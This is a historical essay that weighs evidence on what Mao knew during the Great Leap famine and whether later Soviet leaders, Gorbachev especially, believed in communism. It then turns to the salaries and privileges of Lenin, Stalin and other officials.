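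By late autumn 1958 Mao knew that the Leap was killing people. He expressed concern about 40,000 people who had starved to death in Yunnan. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein 2006) shows that he condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest. He recognised that officials did this partly because they feared being called rightists. In the spring of 1959 he worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation, and in April he wrote to farm team leaders, telling them to ignore unrealistic targets from above and report their yields truthfully.

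Mao understood much of what was wrong several months before he purged anyone for saying so. But he still thought the Leap was sound, and he was slow to accept that there was a real shortage of grain. Early in 1959 Zhao Ziyang, then a party secretary in Guangdong, reported that a search of one county had found 35,000 tonnes of grain that villagers had hidden. Mao circulated the report to other provinces. At a meeting a few days later, he argued that peasants were right to hide food from officials who took too much.

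Peasants facing hunger did hide grain, so the belief was partly true. It was dangerous because it let officials explain an empty granary without admitting a bad harvest. A local official who said his villagers were hiding grain could promise to find it, but saying there was none meant confessing that his earlier claims had been false.

### Two remarks about half the people dying

Some writers think Mao openly accepted mass death, based mainly on two remarks from these months. Jung Chang and Jon Halliday's 2005 biography made the first famous. Chang told Asia Times that Mao had said half of China might well have to die for all his projects to take off.

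Mao did say something like this, at a meeting in Wuchang on 21 November 1958, but the transcript shows him arguing against the projects. He warned provincial leaders that if they took on so much work at once, half the population might die, or a third, or a tenth, which would be 50 million people. In that case, he said, he ought to lose his post and perhaps his head. He told the leaders of Anhui that they could attempt a great deal as long as nobody died. Chang and Halliday treat the comment about his head as an attempt to avoid blame, which is hard to reconcile with his advice to Anhui. Andrew Nathan objected in the London Review of Books that many of their discoveries rest on sources nobody can check. Readers can check the Wuchang transcript, which does not support Chang and Halliday's interpretation.

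The Wuchang speech also shows that by November 1958 Mao could imagine the Leap killing tens of millions of people through overwork, so he could not credibly claim later that nobody had foreseen it.

The second remark comes from a conference in Shanghai in March 1959. In *Key Arguments*, a summary of his book *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), Dikötter quotes Mao as saying it was "better to let half of the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill. He quotes it alongside an order to collect up to a third of all grain. In Asia Society's *Frank Dikötter, Author of 'Mao's Great Famine'* (2011), he used the remark to argue that people were not simply starving but "being starved to death". O'Neill, in *A calamity made by man*, called it irrefutable proof that Mao condoned mass starvation.

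Anthony Garnaut, a historian of China, replied in 2013 by quoting the sentences just before Mao's remark in the same document. In them, Mao argued for cutting the government's 1,078 major industrial projects to 500, because spreading resources evenly would ruin the Leap. On this reading, the "people" who had to die were projects competing for the same materials. Mao's biographer Philip Short and the historian Shen Zhihua also complained that Dikötter had ignored the context.

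Dikötter answered that he had never heard of such a metaphor and asked why Mao would have chosen it during mass starvation. He pointed out that the conference had met to deal with a collapsing economy and a growing famine.

A second record of the meeting, from the Hebei provincial archive, supports Garnaut. The Wilson Center's *The Chairman's Interjections during Comrade Bo Yibo's Report on Industrial Production* (1959) gives Mao's remarks on 26 March while Bo Yibo, who oversaw industry, gave his report. Just after Deng Xiaoping remarked that cutting projects had to be bloody, Mao complained that the managers were too soft-hearted and said that dispersing their strength would wreck the Leap. He asked whether, if nobody had enough to eat, everyone should die or only half. Then he said he would approve all 1,078 projects if the managers could complete them, but saw no point in starting so many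 if they could not. In this version, the remark about deaths is a question, and the whole exchange is about industrial projects.

The Gansu file that Dikötter obtained contains separate sets of remarks for 25 and 26 March, which the Wilson Center lists as *Mao Zedong's Remarks at the March 25, 1959, Meeting in Shanghai* (1959) and *Mao Zedong's Interjections at the March 26, 1959, Meeting in Shanghai* (1959). Dikötter has therefore probably joined a comment about industry from 26 March to an order about grain from the day before.

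The order about grain is more revealing than the disputed remark. Mao said that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the crop, and he told every province to copy Henan, where officials had collected grain early and hard. He based the limit on what the state could safely take rather than on what villagers needed. If the harvest had really been 375 million tonnes, giving up a third would have left each villager with about 450 kilograms, 50 percent more than in 1957. At 200 million tonnes, it would have left only about 240. Mao may still have had something like the higher figure in mind, since a few weeks later Zhou presented 1958 as a year of "great achievements" in *Report on the Work of the Government* (Chou, 1959). But Mao had been telling officials for months to stop sending him false reports, so he had good reason to doubt that figure.

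Bernstein thinks the remark about half the people was hyperbole, like Mao's casual talk of losing half the population in a nuclear war, but that it may still have encouraged subordinates to take grain from people who would die without it. Soon after the conference, somebody in Shandong put up a poster claiming that Chairman Mao had given orders to let half the population starve.

### Lushan and the second wave

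In July 1959 the party leaders gathered at Lushan, a mountain resort, where most of them favoured continuing the retreat from the Leap. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, had commanded armies alongside Mao for decades. According to Scott, when Peng toured Hunan the previous year, a crippled veteran slipped him a note saying that the grain lay scattered while the young and strong were away at the steel mills. On 14 July Peng wrote Mao a private letter. He first praised the Leap's achievements, then criticised the exaggerated reports, the waste and what he called "petty-bourgeois fanaticism".

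Mao had the letter copied for the delegates and attacked it in a speech on 23 July. He accepted responsibility for the drive to double steel output to 10.7 million tonnes in a year, but threatened to go to the countryside and raise a new army if the existing one sided with Peng. He then denounced Peng and his allies as an anti-party clique and dismissed them. A participant recalls in Time's *No Dissent* that he had expected the meeting to correct the radical policies, and that nobody had the courage to defend the men who criticised those policies. The main documents of the meeting appear in *Selected Works of Mao Zedong, Volume VIII* (Mao, 2020).

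Mao must have known that the Leap had gone wrong before he read Peng's letter, because he had already made many of the same criticisms himself. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, also points out that Peng was protesting less about famine than about the follies of the Leap's first phase. Mao probably saw the letter as a challenge to his leadership. Khrushchev criticised communes in public that same week, and Peng had recently been in Eastern Europe, so Mao may sincerely have suspected a plot. That suspicion is relevant to his belief in his own right to rule, but it gave him no reason to think that the harvest had improved.

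After Lushan, an official who reported hunger risked sharing Peng's disgrace. The party labelled 3.65 million officials as rightists in 1959–1960, and in 1961 it admitted that 70 per cent of these labels were wrong. Scott, following the journalist Yang Jisheng, reports that when the food minister promised an excellent harvest, Mao proposed taking 55 million tonnes of grain and telling peasants to eat "chaff and herbs for half the year". The state took 12 million tonnes more than that. Mao evidently expected peasants to go hungry, but he also expected things to improve after one to three years of hardship.

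Local officials could find that much grain only by force. In Shizhu, a county in Sichuan, the authorities tortured village leaders until they agreed to look for hidden grain, and the leaders went home and tortured villagers. One commune secretary announced that any official who did not take part in the beatings was a rightist. Between 20 and 50 per cent of the people in that commune died. Officials also opened letters to Beijing. Bernstein describes a letter to Mao from a propaganda official in Guizhou about the false harvest reports and the starvation. The county secretary had it intercepted, and the writer ended up doing hard labour.

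Most of the victims died between January and April 1960. In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (International Herald Tribune, 2010), Dikötter argues that Mao knew about the famine from the many reports he received and still pressed for more grain. Ó Gráda thinks Dikötter's own book suggests otherwise, since it relies on Mao's doctor, who doubted that Mao really knew what was happening. The doctor saw Mao constantly but did not see everything Mao read. According to Bernstein, Mao promoted the campaign against rightists relentlessly into the spring of 1960, then again expressed concern about abnormal deaths but applied too little pressure to stop them.

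Mao may therefore not have known the scale of the famine that winter. But he had known since 1958 that officials starved peasants and lied about it because they were afraid of being labeled rightists, and after Lushan he made them more afraid. He is said to have complained that people would not tell him the truth. His propaganda chief compared the situation to standing on the Circular Mound Altar in Beijing's Temple of Heaven, where a man who calls out hears his own voice echo from every side.

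### Xinyang and the retreat

In October 1960 Mao received a report that hunger and violence had killed 1.05 million people in Xinyang, 14 per cent of its population. The prefecture had claimed the wheat record in 1958, and Mao had recommended its province's methods to the rest of the country. He was visibly shaken and blamed the deaths on class enemies who he said had taken over local government, though the officials he blamed had mostly been carrying out his policies.

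Within a month, investigators were on their way to the provinces. The party allowed peasants to farm private plots again, and in 1961 it imported grain, sent workers back from industry to the fields and began to close the mess halls. In 1958 Mao had wanted to match Britain in fifteen years or less, but in January 1961 he told the Central Committee that building socialism should take half a century. He had plainly lost confidence in the means, though it is much less clear that he had lost confidence in the goal.

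Mao's quick response suggests that he had not grasped the scale of the deaths before, since he would have learned little from the report if he had knowingly starved Xinyang. But the retreat shows that he could have reduced the killing a year earlier, when he already had enough information to act. John Gray, in the New Statesman (2010), estimates that changing direction in the summer of 1959 could have limited the deaths to millions instead of tens of millions.

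Other leaders were also slow to see what was happening. Liu Shaoqi, second to Mao in the party, supported the Leap until he visited his home village in Hunan in 1961, and then became a fierce critic. The government had publicly blamed the weather, but peasants in the village told him that the disaster was three parts natural and seven parts man-made. Ó Gráda considers the effect of the weather unsettled, and stresses that China was so poor in 1957 that even a moderate mistake could be disastrous. Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, concludes that the weather played only a minor part in Sichuan.

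### How many died

China's registered death rate rose from 10.8 per thousand in 1957 to 25.4 in 1960. In a population of about 660 million, that rise meant almost 10 million extra deaths in 1960, and the official rates for 1958–1961 give about 15 million. Many families and officials did not report deaths, so demographers also use later censuses and surveys. Their estimates range from 18 million to 32.5 million, according to Ó Gráda. Yang counts 36 million. Dikötter starts from the 32.5 million that the historian Cao Shuji calculated from local gazetteers and raises it to at least 45 million, because some archival reports give higher figures than the gazetteers.

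The estimates also depend on how many people would have died anyway. Dikötter assumes a normal death rate of 10 per thousand. Ó Gráda calls this implausibly low, since the rate was probably about 25 soon after the revolution and could hardly have fallen so far in under a decade. For a population of this size, each additional death per thousand in the normal rate lowers a four-year estimate by about 2.6 million. A normal rate of 15 would therefore lower the estimate by 13 million, even if the total number of deaths stayed the same.

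Politics affects the counting as well. An official party history gave 10 million deaths, according to Asia Sentinel's *China's Shiny New History* (2011). ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* describes the mathematician Sun Jingxian as the best-known of the Chinese scholars who say that bad statistical work has inflated the totals. On the other side, Ó Gráda suspects that people treat the number of deaths as a measure of guilt. The number is a poor measure of what Mao knew, because he could have been unaware of 45 million deaths or fully aware of 18 million.

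### Ignorance, wilfulness or intent

Dikötter judges the party leadership more harshly than anyone else. He calls it "largely a myth" that the state took too much grain because it overestimated the harvest, and says this explanation is at most partly true for the autumn of 1958. He thinks that in most cases the party knew very well that it was starving people. This is convincing for the officials who searched empty houses, but their knowledge does not show what Mao knew.

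Yang, whose father starved to death in 1959, blames a system that left Mao hearing mostly what he wanted to hear. In *Tombstone* he describes Mao as alternating between believing absurd claims and suspecting that his ministers were afraid of him. Yang does not excuse Mao, who had done more than anyone to build that system. In *China's Road to Disaster* (1999), Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun find that Mao dominated his colleagues so completely that they deferred to him even against their own judgment. They therefore hold him chiefly responsible for starting the Leap and for reviving it. Sun, one of Dikötter's harshest critics, called Dikötter's use of the March 1959 remark fraud.

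Ó Gráda accuses Mao of "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance", which he distinguishes from knowingly starving millions. Bernstein calls it "wilfulness". He argues that Mao should have known from the first phase of the Leap what harm reviving it would do, and chose to ignore this for the sake of extreme goals. Bramall objects to blaming the whole disaster on Mao and the central leadership, though he agrees that their zeal contributed significantly to the deaths. The large differences between provinces support his objection, because Mao's orders went to all of them.

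Bernstein's verdict fits the sequence of events best. Until the autumn of 1958, Mao was mostly deceived by officials whom he had taught to mislead him. From then until Lushan, he knew that people were dying and made real but limited attempts to stop it. After Lushan, he punished those who might have told him more, and demanded grain from the countryside although he had already been warned that people there were hungry. Calling this intentional killing would require evidence that he expected millions of deaths in the winter of 1959–1960 and went ahead anyway. Any such evidence is probably in the closed Central Archives, among the papers that reached him that winter.

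## Loss of belief in the later Soviet elite and Gorbachev's late conviction

In October 1961 the Soviet Communist Party adopted a programme promising that people already alive would live under communism. Khrushchev expected the country to overtake the United States in output per head by 1970 and to be communist "in the main" by 1980, when nobody would pay for housing, buses or lunch at work. Thirty years later most of the Moscow elite seem to have preferred capitalism, though Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, still called himself a socialist.

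### Khrushchev's timetable

The programme required industry to produce at least six times as much in 1980 as in 1960, which meant growing by more than 9 per cent a year. Although people could check a promise with a date, the date is only weak evidence that Khrushchev was confident. He was 67 and would have been 86 when the main promise fell due, so a cynic in his position could have made it for the applause at little risk.

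Khrushchev's campaign against religion is better evidence that he believed in the promise. Between 1959 and 1964 the authorities closed most of the places of worship that had reopened since 1941, and arrested or deported many clergy and believers. Pospielovsky, in *A History of Marxist Leninist Atheism and Soviet Antireligious Policies*, says they did this under the "pretext" that communism was imminent and incompatible with faith in the supernatural. "Pretext" is probably the wrong word, because the Orthodox leadership had supported the government since the war. Khrushchev had little reason to restart the quarrel if he was interested only in power, but much more if he expected a communist society soon.

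After his colleagues removed him in 1964, Khrushchev dictated memoirs that criticised much of what the party had done but still defended its goal. His successors stopped mentioning the deadline for achieving communism and began to describe the country as a "developed socialist society", a stage that could last indefinitely. The party did not formally drop the date until 1986. Meanwhile, school posters carried Leonid Brezhnev's portrait and promised the bright future of communism, as Khrushchev's great-granddaughter recalls in The Moscow Times' *In the Khrushchev Home, History Still Existed*.

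### Brezhnev and his niece

In *The World I Left Behind*, a 1995 memoir by Brezhnev's niece Luba, Brezhnev tells his brother Yakov, her father, that communism is a tale for popular consumption. He says the people have lost their church and their tsar and need something to believe in.

If Brezhnev said this and meant it, he was cynical about the goal. But the only witness published it decades later, after she had emigrated and he had died. According to the Kirkus review of *The World I Left Behind*, the KGB went far beyond watching her after she began an affair with an East German colonel in the 1960s, so she had good reason to resent the system. Publishers also like family memoirs for remarks like this. Relatives can be good witnesses to how a leader lived and whom he trusted, but nobody can check their versions of private conversations. Even if the quotation is accurate, Brezhnev may have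 been joking with his brother, as a believer might.

Firmer evidence comes from the diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, deputy head of the Central Committee's department for relations with foreign communist parties and later Gorbachev's foreign policy aide. In January 1977, he described in *The Diary of Anatoly S. Chernyaev, 1977* how a group of officials wrote a speech for Brezhnev to give in the city of Tula. When the draft mentioned two disarmament proposals, Brezhnev asked what they meant and who had suggested them, although he had presented both himself about two months earlier. He practised the forceful passages and asked whether they sounded important, but he wept at the pages on the defence of Tula in 1941.

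Historians can learn almost nothing about Brezhnev's beliefs from his later speeches, because he barely followed them himself. His tears suggest that the war moved him far more than doctrine did. He was more alert in 1972, when the National Security Archive's *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary, 1972* (2012) describes him as already "essentially non-ideological" with foreign leaders. He negotiated with Richard Nixon while American planes were bombing communist Vietnam, and he preferred the French president to the leader of the French communists. This is only weak evidence against belief, since Lenin was also willing to negotiate with capitalist governments.

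### Private doubts in the apparatus

Chernyaev's own doubts are easier to document. He opened his diary for 1977 with a conversation about "our despair" and "the dead end we find ourselves in". Two years later, he wrote in *The Diary of Anatoly S. Chernyaev, 1979* that "we no longer know what 'Marxism-Leninism' is" and that officials leafed through Marx and Engels only for suitable quotations. Visiting London that winter, he was frustrated that the shops were full of wonderful things while ordinary goods were still a problem at home.

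He still respected Marx. He was reading *The Alternative* by Rudolf Bahro, an East German whose government had imprisoned him for writing it, and he thought it the most powerful work of theory since the Marxist classics. He remarked that some dissidents were really studying Marx and Lenin, unlike his own colleagues.

Chernyaev's superior, Boris Ponomarev, seems to have believed in the class struggle while knowing that his speeches gave a false picture of its results. He had joined the party as a teenager during the civil war. In 1977 he lost an argument over whether to press a visiting Italian minister about an American submarine base, and complained to Chernyaev in the car that the others had completely forgotten that "we are in a class war". He had nothing obvious to gain by saying this to a subordinate. In February 1979 he was preparing to speak to voters in provincial towns where, he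 supposed, there was no meat, butter or even milk. He told Chernyaev that they would have to cheer people up with talk of unemployment and inflation under capitalism, and laughed grimly.

The leaders' private reports were also more pessimistic than their propaganda. Chernyaev noted in January 1976 that Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, had told the Politburo that hundreds of thousands of people were acting against the regime or ready to do so.

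The diary warrants some caution because Chernyaev edited it before publication, after the Soviet collapse had made early doubters look wise, and he clearly added explanations to some passages later. But he also recorded things that do him little credit, such as his pride in speeches he had ghostwritten for Brezhnev.

Officials who doubted the doctrine still could not drop it. In 1974 Chernyaev called the country "an ideological superpower", according to the National Security Archive's *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary, 1974* (2014), and thought it needed its ideology to keep its following abroad and its legitimacy at home. By January 1981 censors were letting a good deal of criticism through, but Chernyaev wrote in *The Diary of Anatoly Chernyaev 1981* that the main thing was not to touch the subject of personal power, "which, of course, is identified with Soviet power, with Marxism-Leninism".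 An official who understood Marxism-Leninism this way could defend it without holding any view about a classless society.

### Repeating the form

Alexei Yurchak, an anthropologist who grew up in Leningrad, thinks that asking whether people believed the official language overlooks how most of them used it. In *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2006), he separates what a statement describes from what a person accomplishes by making it. When a member of the Komsomol, the party's youth league, raised his hand for a resolution, he was usually showing that he was an ordinary member in good standing, not that he agreed with the resolution. Voting this way got the meeting over with and left him free to do things he cared about.

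Yurchak traces this habit to Stalin's death. Stalin had acted as the final editor of the party's language, and after he died nobody had the authority to decide which new wording was correct. Writers protected themselves by copying old texts, so the phrases became longer, more standard and less connected to anything outside them. Russia.Post describes a similar routine in Soviet film studios, which spent freely on films about Marx and Lenin that they knew would fail.

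If Yurchak is right, slogans from the 1970s cannot be used to tell believers from cynics, because neither group thought about their content and nobody expected the words to convey a belief. Many of Yurchak's subjects valued equality, education and mutual help, and considered these socialist values, but ignored the slogans about them.

His evidence comes mostly from educated city people of the last Soviet generation, and includes interviews they gave after the collapse. They didn't have to govern, whereas a minister who ignored the wording of a resolution on agriculture still had to decide what to pay for grain. Yet Brezhnev's failure to recognise his own disarmament proposals suggests that the habit had spread to the top leadership.

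### What the Moscow elite wanted in 1991

In June 1991 the political scientist Judith Kullberg studied members of the Moscow elite and grouped them by the kind of society they favoured. The economist David Kotz and the journalist Fred Weir used her results in *Revolution from Above* (1997) to argue that the party-state elite had given up on socialism. The table compares the share of the elite in each group with the results of a May 1991 poll of the Russian public, reported in Pew Research Center's *Pulse of Europe II Topline*.

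| Preferred society | Moscow elite, June 1991 (%) | Russian public, May 1991 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Communism or the existing kind of socialism (for the elite, includes nationalists) | 10 | 10 |
| A more democratic socialism | 12 | 36 |
| Some form of capitalism | 77 | 40 |
| Other or no opinion | 1 | 14 |

Of the 40 per cent of the public who chose capitalism, more than half wanted the Scandinavian kind. The gap between elite and public outlasted the Soviet Union. In *Liberal Elites, Socialist Masses, and Problems of Russian Democracy*, Kullberg and William Zimmerman found it again in surveys from 1992–93 and 1995.

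Kullberg's sample was probably small, since her figures of 9.6, 12.3 and 76.7 per cent match 7, 9 and 56 people out of 73. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten points either way, which still leaves a clear majority for capitalism. A bigger problem is that everyone in the sample came from Moscow. Green Left's *Soviet polls reveal changing moods* notes that the city had an unusually large, westward-looking intelligentsia and was the base of the main groups campaigning for capitalism. But it also cites a poll in which 48 per cent of Muscovites favoured a socialist society, so the elite apparently differed from other Muscovites as well.

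The date matters most because by June 1991 the economy was collapsing and nobody needed to profess communism to get ahead. Some of these people may have concealed their disbelief for years, while others may have only just changed their minds. Opinion was changing fast, and in the Los Angeles Times' *The Pulse of Europe*, the share of Russians who wanted simply to continue as a socialist society fell from 13 to 6 per cent between May and September. (Its May figures differ slightly from Pew's.) The June survey is therefore good evidence that few leading Muscovites were ready to defend the old system in 1991, but it cannot show what they believed in 1975.

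Kotz and Weir add that officials who managed state property stood to become its owners under capitalism. Hahn (2015), in *Perestroika's Demise*, likewise describes the collapse as a revolution from above, in which one faction of the elite fought another. If they are right, some of the elite changed their opinions because it was in their financial interest.

### Where the belief went

Stalin had most of the Old Bolsheviks shot, and the officials who replaced them, including Brezhnev, owed their careers to the purge. The biography *Brezhnev The Making of a Statesman* opens with a 1924 photograph of him at eighteen, wearing a tie and posing with his brother and sister as an amateur theatre troupe. Nothing about him looks revolutionary. But the Terror killed doubters as well as believers, and it spared believers such as Khrushchev and Ponomarev, so it cannot explain the loss of faith on its own.

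Career incentives explain more of the later elite's loss of belief. Kotkin told Patel that Stalin had no job, profession or income from his late teens until his late thirties, and spent much of that time in prison or exile. Few people would have joined the underground party for a career. By January 1990, according to McAllister and White, the party had over 19 million members, and most good careers in government or industry required a party card. The rules for admission and promotion no longer filtered out people who did not care about communism, though they did filter out people who took it too literally, such as Bahro in East Germany.

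Contact with the West undermined what the party said about living standards, even for people who never left the country. In Conversations with Tyler's *Stephen Kotkin on Stalin, Power, and the Art of Biography* (2024), Kotkin recalls that when he lived in the steel town of Magnitogorsk in the 1980s, people who had seen foreign films asked him whether shops abroad were really like the ones on screen, and whether Western workers were ever allowed to go on holiday. But people could know that Western shops were full and still believe in socialism. Ponomarev travelled constantly and remained a class warrior. Gorbachev's trips to Western Europe in the 1970s made him wonder why people in his own country lived so much worse, and he concluded that socialism needed reform.

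Slezkine, who treats Bolshevism as a sect, thinks the faith died because parents did not pass it on to their children. In David-Fox's summary of the argument, Marxism contained little about marriage, children or everyday morals, so Communists had no guidance on how to be Communists at home. They gave their children Tolstoy to read instead of Marx, and in Slezkine's phrase were "digging the grave of their revolution". This may well be true of the families in the House of Government, but most of the men who later ran the country did not grow up in such families. Brezhnev came from a steelworker's household and Gorbachev from a peasant one, and they learned their Marxism from schools and the party.

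Gorbachev's family history suggests that belief could survive repression. His maternal grandfather, Pantelei Gopkalo, chaired a collective farm and was arrested in 1937. He came home after more than a year, told his relatives once how the police had tortured him, and insisted that Stalin did not know. Gorbachev joined the party at 21.

### Gorbachev returns to Lenin

Gorbachev became general secretary in March 1985. In speeches and in his 1987 book *Perestroika*, he presented his reforms as a return to Lenin, especially the Lenin of the New Economic Policy. This was convenient, and anyone who wanted to change the party's course without attacking its founder would have done the same. *Civic Culture* notes that in the late 1980s critics from the party leadership to the dissidents blamed Stalin above all, which was "a neat way to exonerate oneself" and kept blame off the political system.

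Gorbachev invoked Lenin in private as well as in public. Chernyaev recalled that Gorbachev kept Lenin's works on his desk, read passages aloud and admired their relevance. He could hardly have needed to convince Chernyaev, who had doubted the official creed for years. Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol, which he began within weeks of taking office, is also hard to explain as calculation, because it made him unpopular and cost the state a great deal of tax revenue.

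In 1989 Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, although several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers were stationed in East Germany alone. This is consistent with a belief that socialism was worth having only if people chose it, but the Soviet Union was also short of money and needed Western goodwill. Brezhnev had also been reluctant to use force. Unredacted's *2021 Documents in Review Anatoly Chernyaev's 1981 Diary* (2021) reports that he strongly preferred not to send troops into Poland in 1981, and new convictions are unlikely to explain his reluctance. Gorbachev's restraint is more impressive because he maintained it as one ally after another left, although this increasingly damaged his standing with the army and the party.

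Gorbachev was slow to give up the party's monopoly on power. In December 1989 he resisted a debate on Article 6 of the constitution, which guaranteed it. He gave way in February 1990 after huge demonstrations in Moscow. In March the Congress of People's Deputies amended the article and, in the same week, elected him president of the Soviet Union. This moved his own power from the party to the state, which may have been political calculation. Still, he had accepted that the party would have to compete for votes, which Lenin never accepted. He did not face a popular election himself, and the New York Review of Books reports that his approval rating fell below 20 per cent in 1990.

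The clearest test of Gorbachev's belief came in August 1991, when the head of the KGB, the defence minister and other senior Communists held him at his villa in the Crimea and tried to take over the government. The coup collapsed within three days. When he returned to Moscow, he told a press conference that he was still committed to socialism and would fight for the renewal of the party. In the Los Angeles Times polls, about 70 per cent of Russians viewed the party unfavourably both before and after the coup, while favourable opinions of Gorbachev rose from 30 to 56 per cent. A cynic would almost certainly have denounced the party whose leaders had just betrayed him, as the public and many of his former colleagues did.

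Gorbachev may not have grasped the public mood after three days of isolation, and two days later he resigned as general secretary and advised the Central Committee to dissolve itself. His first reaction is therefore better evidence of his beliefs than of his judgment. The socialism he was defending had also changed. The draft programme he had given the party that summer was close to Western social democracy and treated communism as a distant ideal at most.

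### The civilians Soviet troops killed

Soviet troops killed civilians while Gorbachev was in power, so his reputation for renouncing force needs qualifying. In Tbilisi in April 1989, soldiers used gas and sharpened spades against demonstrators, and about 20 people died, most of them women. In January 1990, troops entered Baku and killed more than 100 people. In Vilnius a year later, they killed 14 civilians while seizing the television tower.

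Gorbachev denied ordering the attacks in Tbilisi and Vilnius, and historians still disagree about how much he knew beforehand. He bears responsibility for Baku, because he signed the decree for a state of emergency there and defended it afterwards. Mobs had murdered dozens of Armenians in the city, but by the time the army arrived, that violence had largely stopped and local nationalists were close to taking power. Gorbachev was evidently willing to use force to hold the Soviet Union together, though in each case he was unwilling to continue it on the scale that might have worked.

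### Conviction or miscalculation

In *The Soviet Union*, Archie Brown argues that Gorbachev had abandoned the communist system by 1989–90, well before the state broke up, and that the two events need separate explanations. Elsewhere Brown describes him as a Communist reformer who became a social democrat in office. William Taubman's 2017 biography portrays him as a principled man who strongly disliked bloodshed and overestimated how quickly he could make the country democratic.

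In *Collapse* (2021), Vladislav Zubok agrees that Gorbachev was an idealist inspired by Lenin, but blames him for wrecking the state's finances with half-understood reforms and then refusing to use the powers he had. In *Armageddon Averted* (2001), Kotkin argues that Gorbachev's belief in a humane socialism was itself destructive. The party held together what was formally a federation of republics, so when Gorbachev weakened the party to revive socialism, he unintentionally allowed the republics to break away.

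None of the four thinks Gorbachev was a fraud, and they disagree mainly about how much his mistakes mattered. He could have been sincere and still miscalculated. Zubok and Kotkin seem right that he did not understand what kept the system running. Brown is probably right that his ideas changed, which helps explain why he did not reverse course once the damage was clear. By 1990 he no longer thought the party had a right to rule unopposed, so he no longer thought saving its monopoly justified much bloodshed.

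### The Chinese lesson

Chinese leaders studied the Soviet collapse closely. One of them, Xi Jinping, came from a family with strong reasons to lose its faith. *The Party's Interests Come First* (2025), Joseph Torigian's biography of Xi's father, Xi Zhongxun, describes how fellow communists imprisoned him during a purge in 1935. In 1962 Mao removed him from the government over a novel that supposedly promoted a disgraced rival, and he spent the next sixteen years out of favor, part of them in detention. Red Guards paraded and beat him, and one of his daughters died during the Cultural Revolution. After 1978 he returned to high office, helped open Guangdong to foreign business, and stayed loyal to the party until he died in 2002.

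Torigian takes this loyalty seriously and shows that Communists of Xi's generation could regard suffering inflicted by the party as a test that strengthened them. But as evidence of belief, Xi's loyalty has the same weakness as Bukharin's letters, because only the party could clear his name or protect his children, and he had no other career to return to. His loyalty is strong evidence that he was attached to the party, the center of his life since his teens, but much weaker evidence that he believed in a future classless society.

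Xi Jinping applied repeatedly to join the Chinese Communist Party while his father was still in disgrace, and it admitted him in 1974. He may have inherited his father's faith, or he may have seen that nobody could rise in China without joining the party. If he did inherit it, Slezkine's explanation would need narrowing, because a communist family could pass on its loyalty even after the party had nearly destroyed the family.

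In December 2012, a few weeks after becoming party leader, Xi Jinping told officials in Guangdong that the Soviet party had fallen largely because its ideals and convictions had wavered. According to leaked notes of the speech, he added that the Soviet party had more members relative to population than the Chinese party, yet nobody had been man enough to resist. He was right about the membership, which was roughly 6.6 per cent of the Soviet population in 1990 and 6.3 per cent of China's in 2012.

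Xi's explanation that the Soviet party fell because its elite lost their belief is only partly right. The elite had stopped believing, and few of them defended the party in 1991. But belief had already been fading under Brezhnev, and the party stayed securely in power throughout his rule. It fell under Gorbachev, who took socialism more seriously than Brezhnev had. However, he stopped believing that the party had an exclusive right to rule, and Xi's remarks make most sense as a warning to his officials never to lose that belief.

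## How communist leaders lived and what it shows

Admirers of the leaders cite Lenin's small salary and Mao's patched clothes as proof of sincerity, while critics cite the villas and the shops reserved for officials as proof of fraud. A Soviet or Chinese official who no longer expected communism to arrive still had a reason to defend the party, because it supplied his flat, food and holidays.

### Lenin's salary and the party maximum

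In November 1917 Lenin drafted a decree limiting the pay of people's commissars (ministers) to 500 roubles a month, plus 100 for each relative who could not work. The next spring his office manager, Vladimir Bonch-Bruyevich, raised Lenin's own pay to 800. Lenin asked him to justify this and got no answer. In a letter of 23 May 1918, *To V. D. Bonch-Bruyevich* (Lenin, 1933), he called the increase obviously illegal and gave him a "severe reprimand". In January 1920 Lenin sent him a note with 4,000 roubles to pay for his own library and asked for the receipts (Lenin, 1926).

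Lenin put feeding his colleagues ahead of principle. In May 1919 he calculated that Alexander Tsiurupa, the food commissar, earned 2,000 roubles a month, while one dinner a day for his family of seven cost 2,520. Lenin asked for Tsiurupa's salary to be doubled. Eight days later he drafted *Salaries for Specialists* (Lenin, 1945), which let the commissariats pay experts more than 3,000 roubles. That August he wanted grants for senior officials because he had heard that some were starving. If the food commissar could not feed his family on his pay, it is hard to believe that the Bolsheviks had taken power to get rich.

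Lenin also used a manor house at Gorki, south of Moscow, which the state had taken from a textile magnate's widow. He first went there in September 1918 to recover from gunshot wounds, and he died there in 1924. His wife, Nadezhda Krupskaya, recalled that they chose the smallest room, which still had three large windows and three tall mirrors. A guarded country house was a reasonable place for a wounded head of government, but it meant his salary no longer reflected how well he lived.

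The limit on commissars' pay grew into a general ceiling for Communists, called the party maximum. The dissident historian Roy Medvedev says, in a passage reprinted as *The Soviet opposition* (Medvedev, 1972), that it mostly held until the end of the 1920s. Then prices rose faster than wages, and high officials got their own shops and canteens with fixed prices, followed by their own hospitals, rest homes and dachas (country houses).

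On 8 February 1932 the Politburo abolished the pay ceiling for specialists and most factory managers. The resolution, translated in neodemocracy's *On the rates for communist business executives and engineering and technical personnel* (2020), gave Communist specialists the same pay as non-party ones and set new limits for directors by industry and size of enterprise. The head of a steelworks producing over 450,000 tonnes could earn 700 roubles a month, and the head of a pig farm with more than 3,000 sows could earn 500. Exceptional organisers could earn 900, when the average wage was about 120. The Politburo also wanted taxes and rents adjusted so that they would not reduce the increases.

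These salaries broke Lenin's 1917 commitment that officials would earn no more than a competent worker, although, like the wage differences Stalin had defended the year before, they did not break Marx's promise. The closed shops are harder to defend. Officials could say that they needed a reliable supply of food while it was scarce, but as Medvedev points out, their privileges grew after rationing ended in 1935.

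### Comforts that belonged to the post

Stalin dressed plainly and left few belongings. The State Historical Museum's *I. V. Stalin* lists the marshal's uniform he wore at the 1945 victory parade and 25 pipes, most of them presents for his seventieth birthday. The list is incomplete because Lavrenty Beria, his security chief, had the staff pack up his things the day after he died, according to Times Higher Education's *Poisoned ink*. Books were the only thing he collected on a large scale. In 1956 the Lenin Library asked for 72 of its own books back from his collection, Roberts reports in *Guide to Fond 558, Opis’ 3*.

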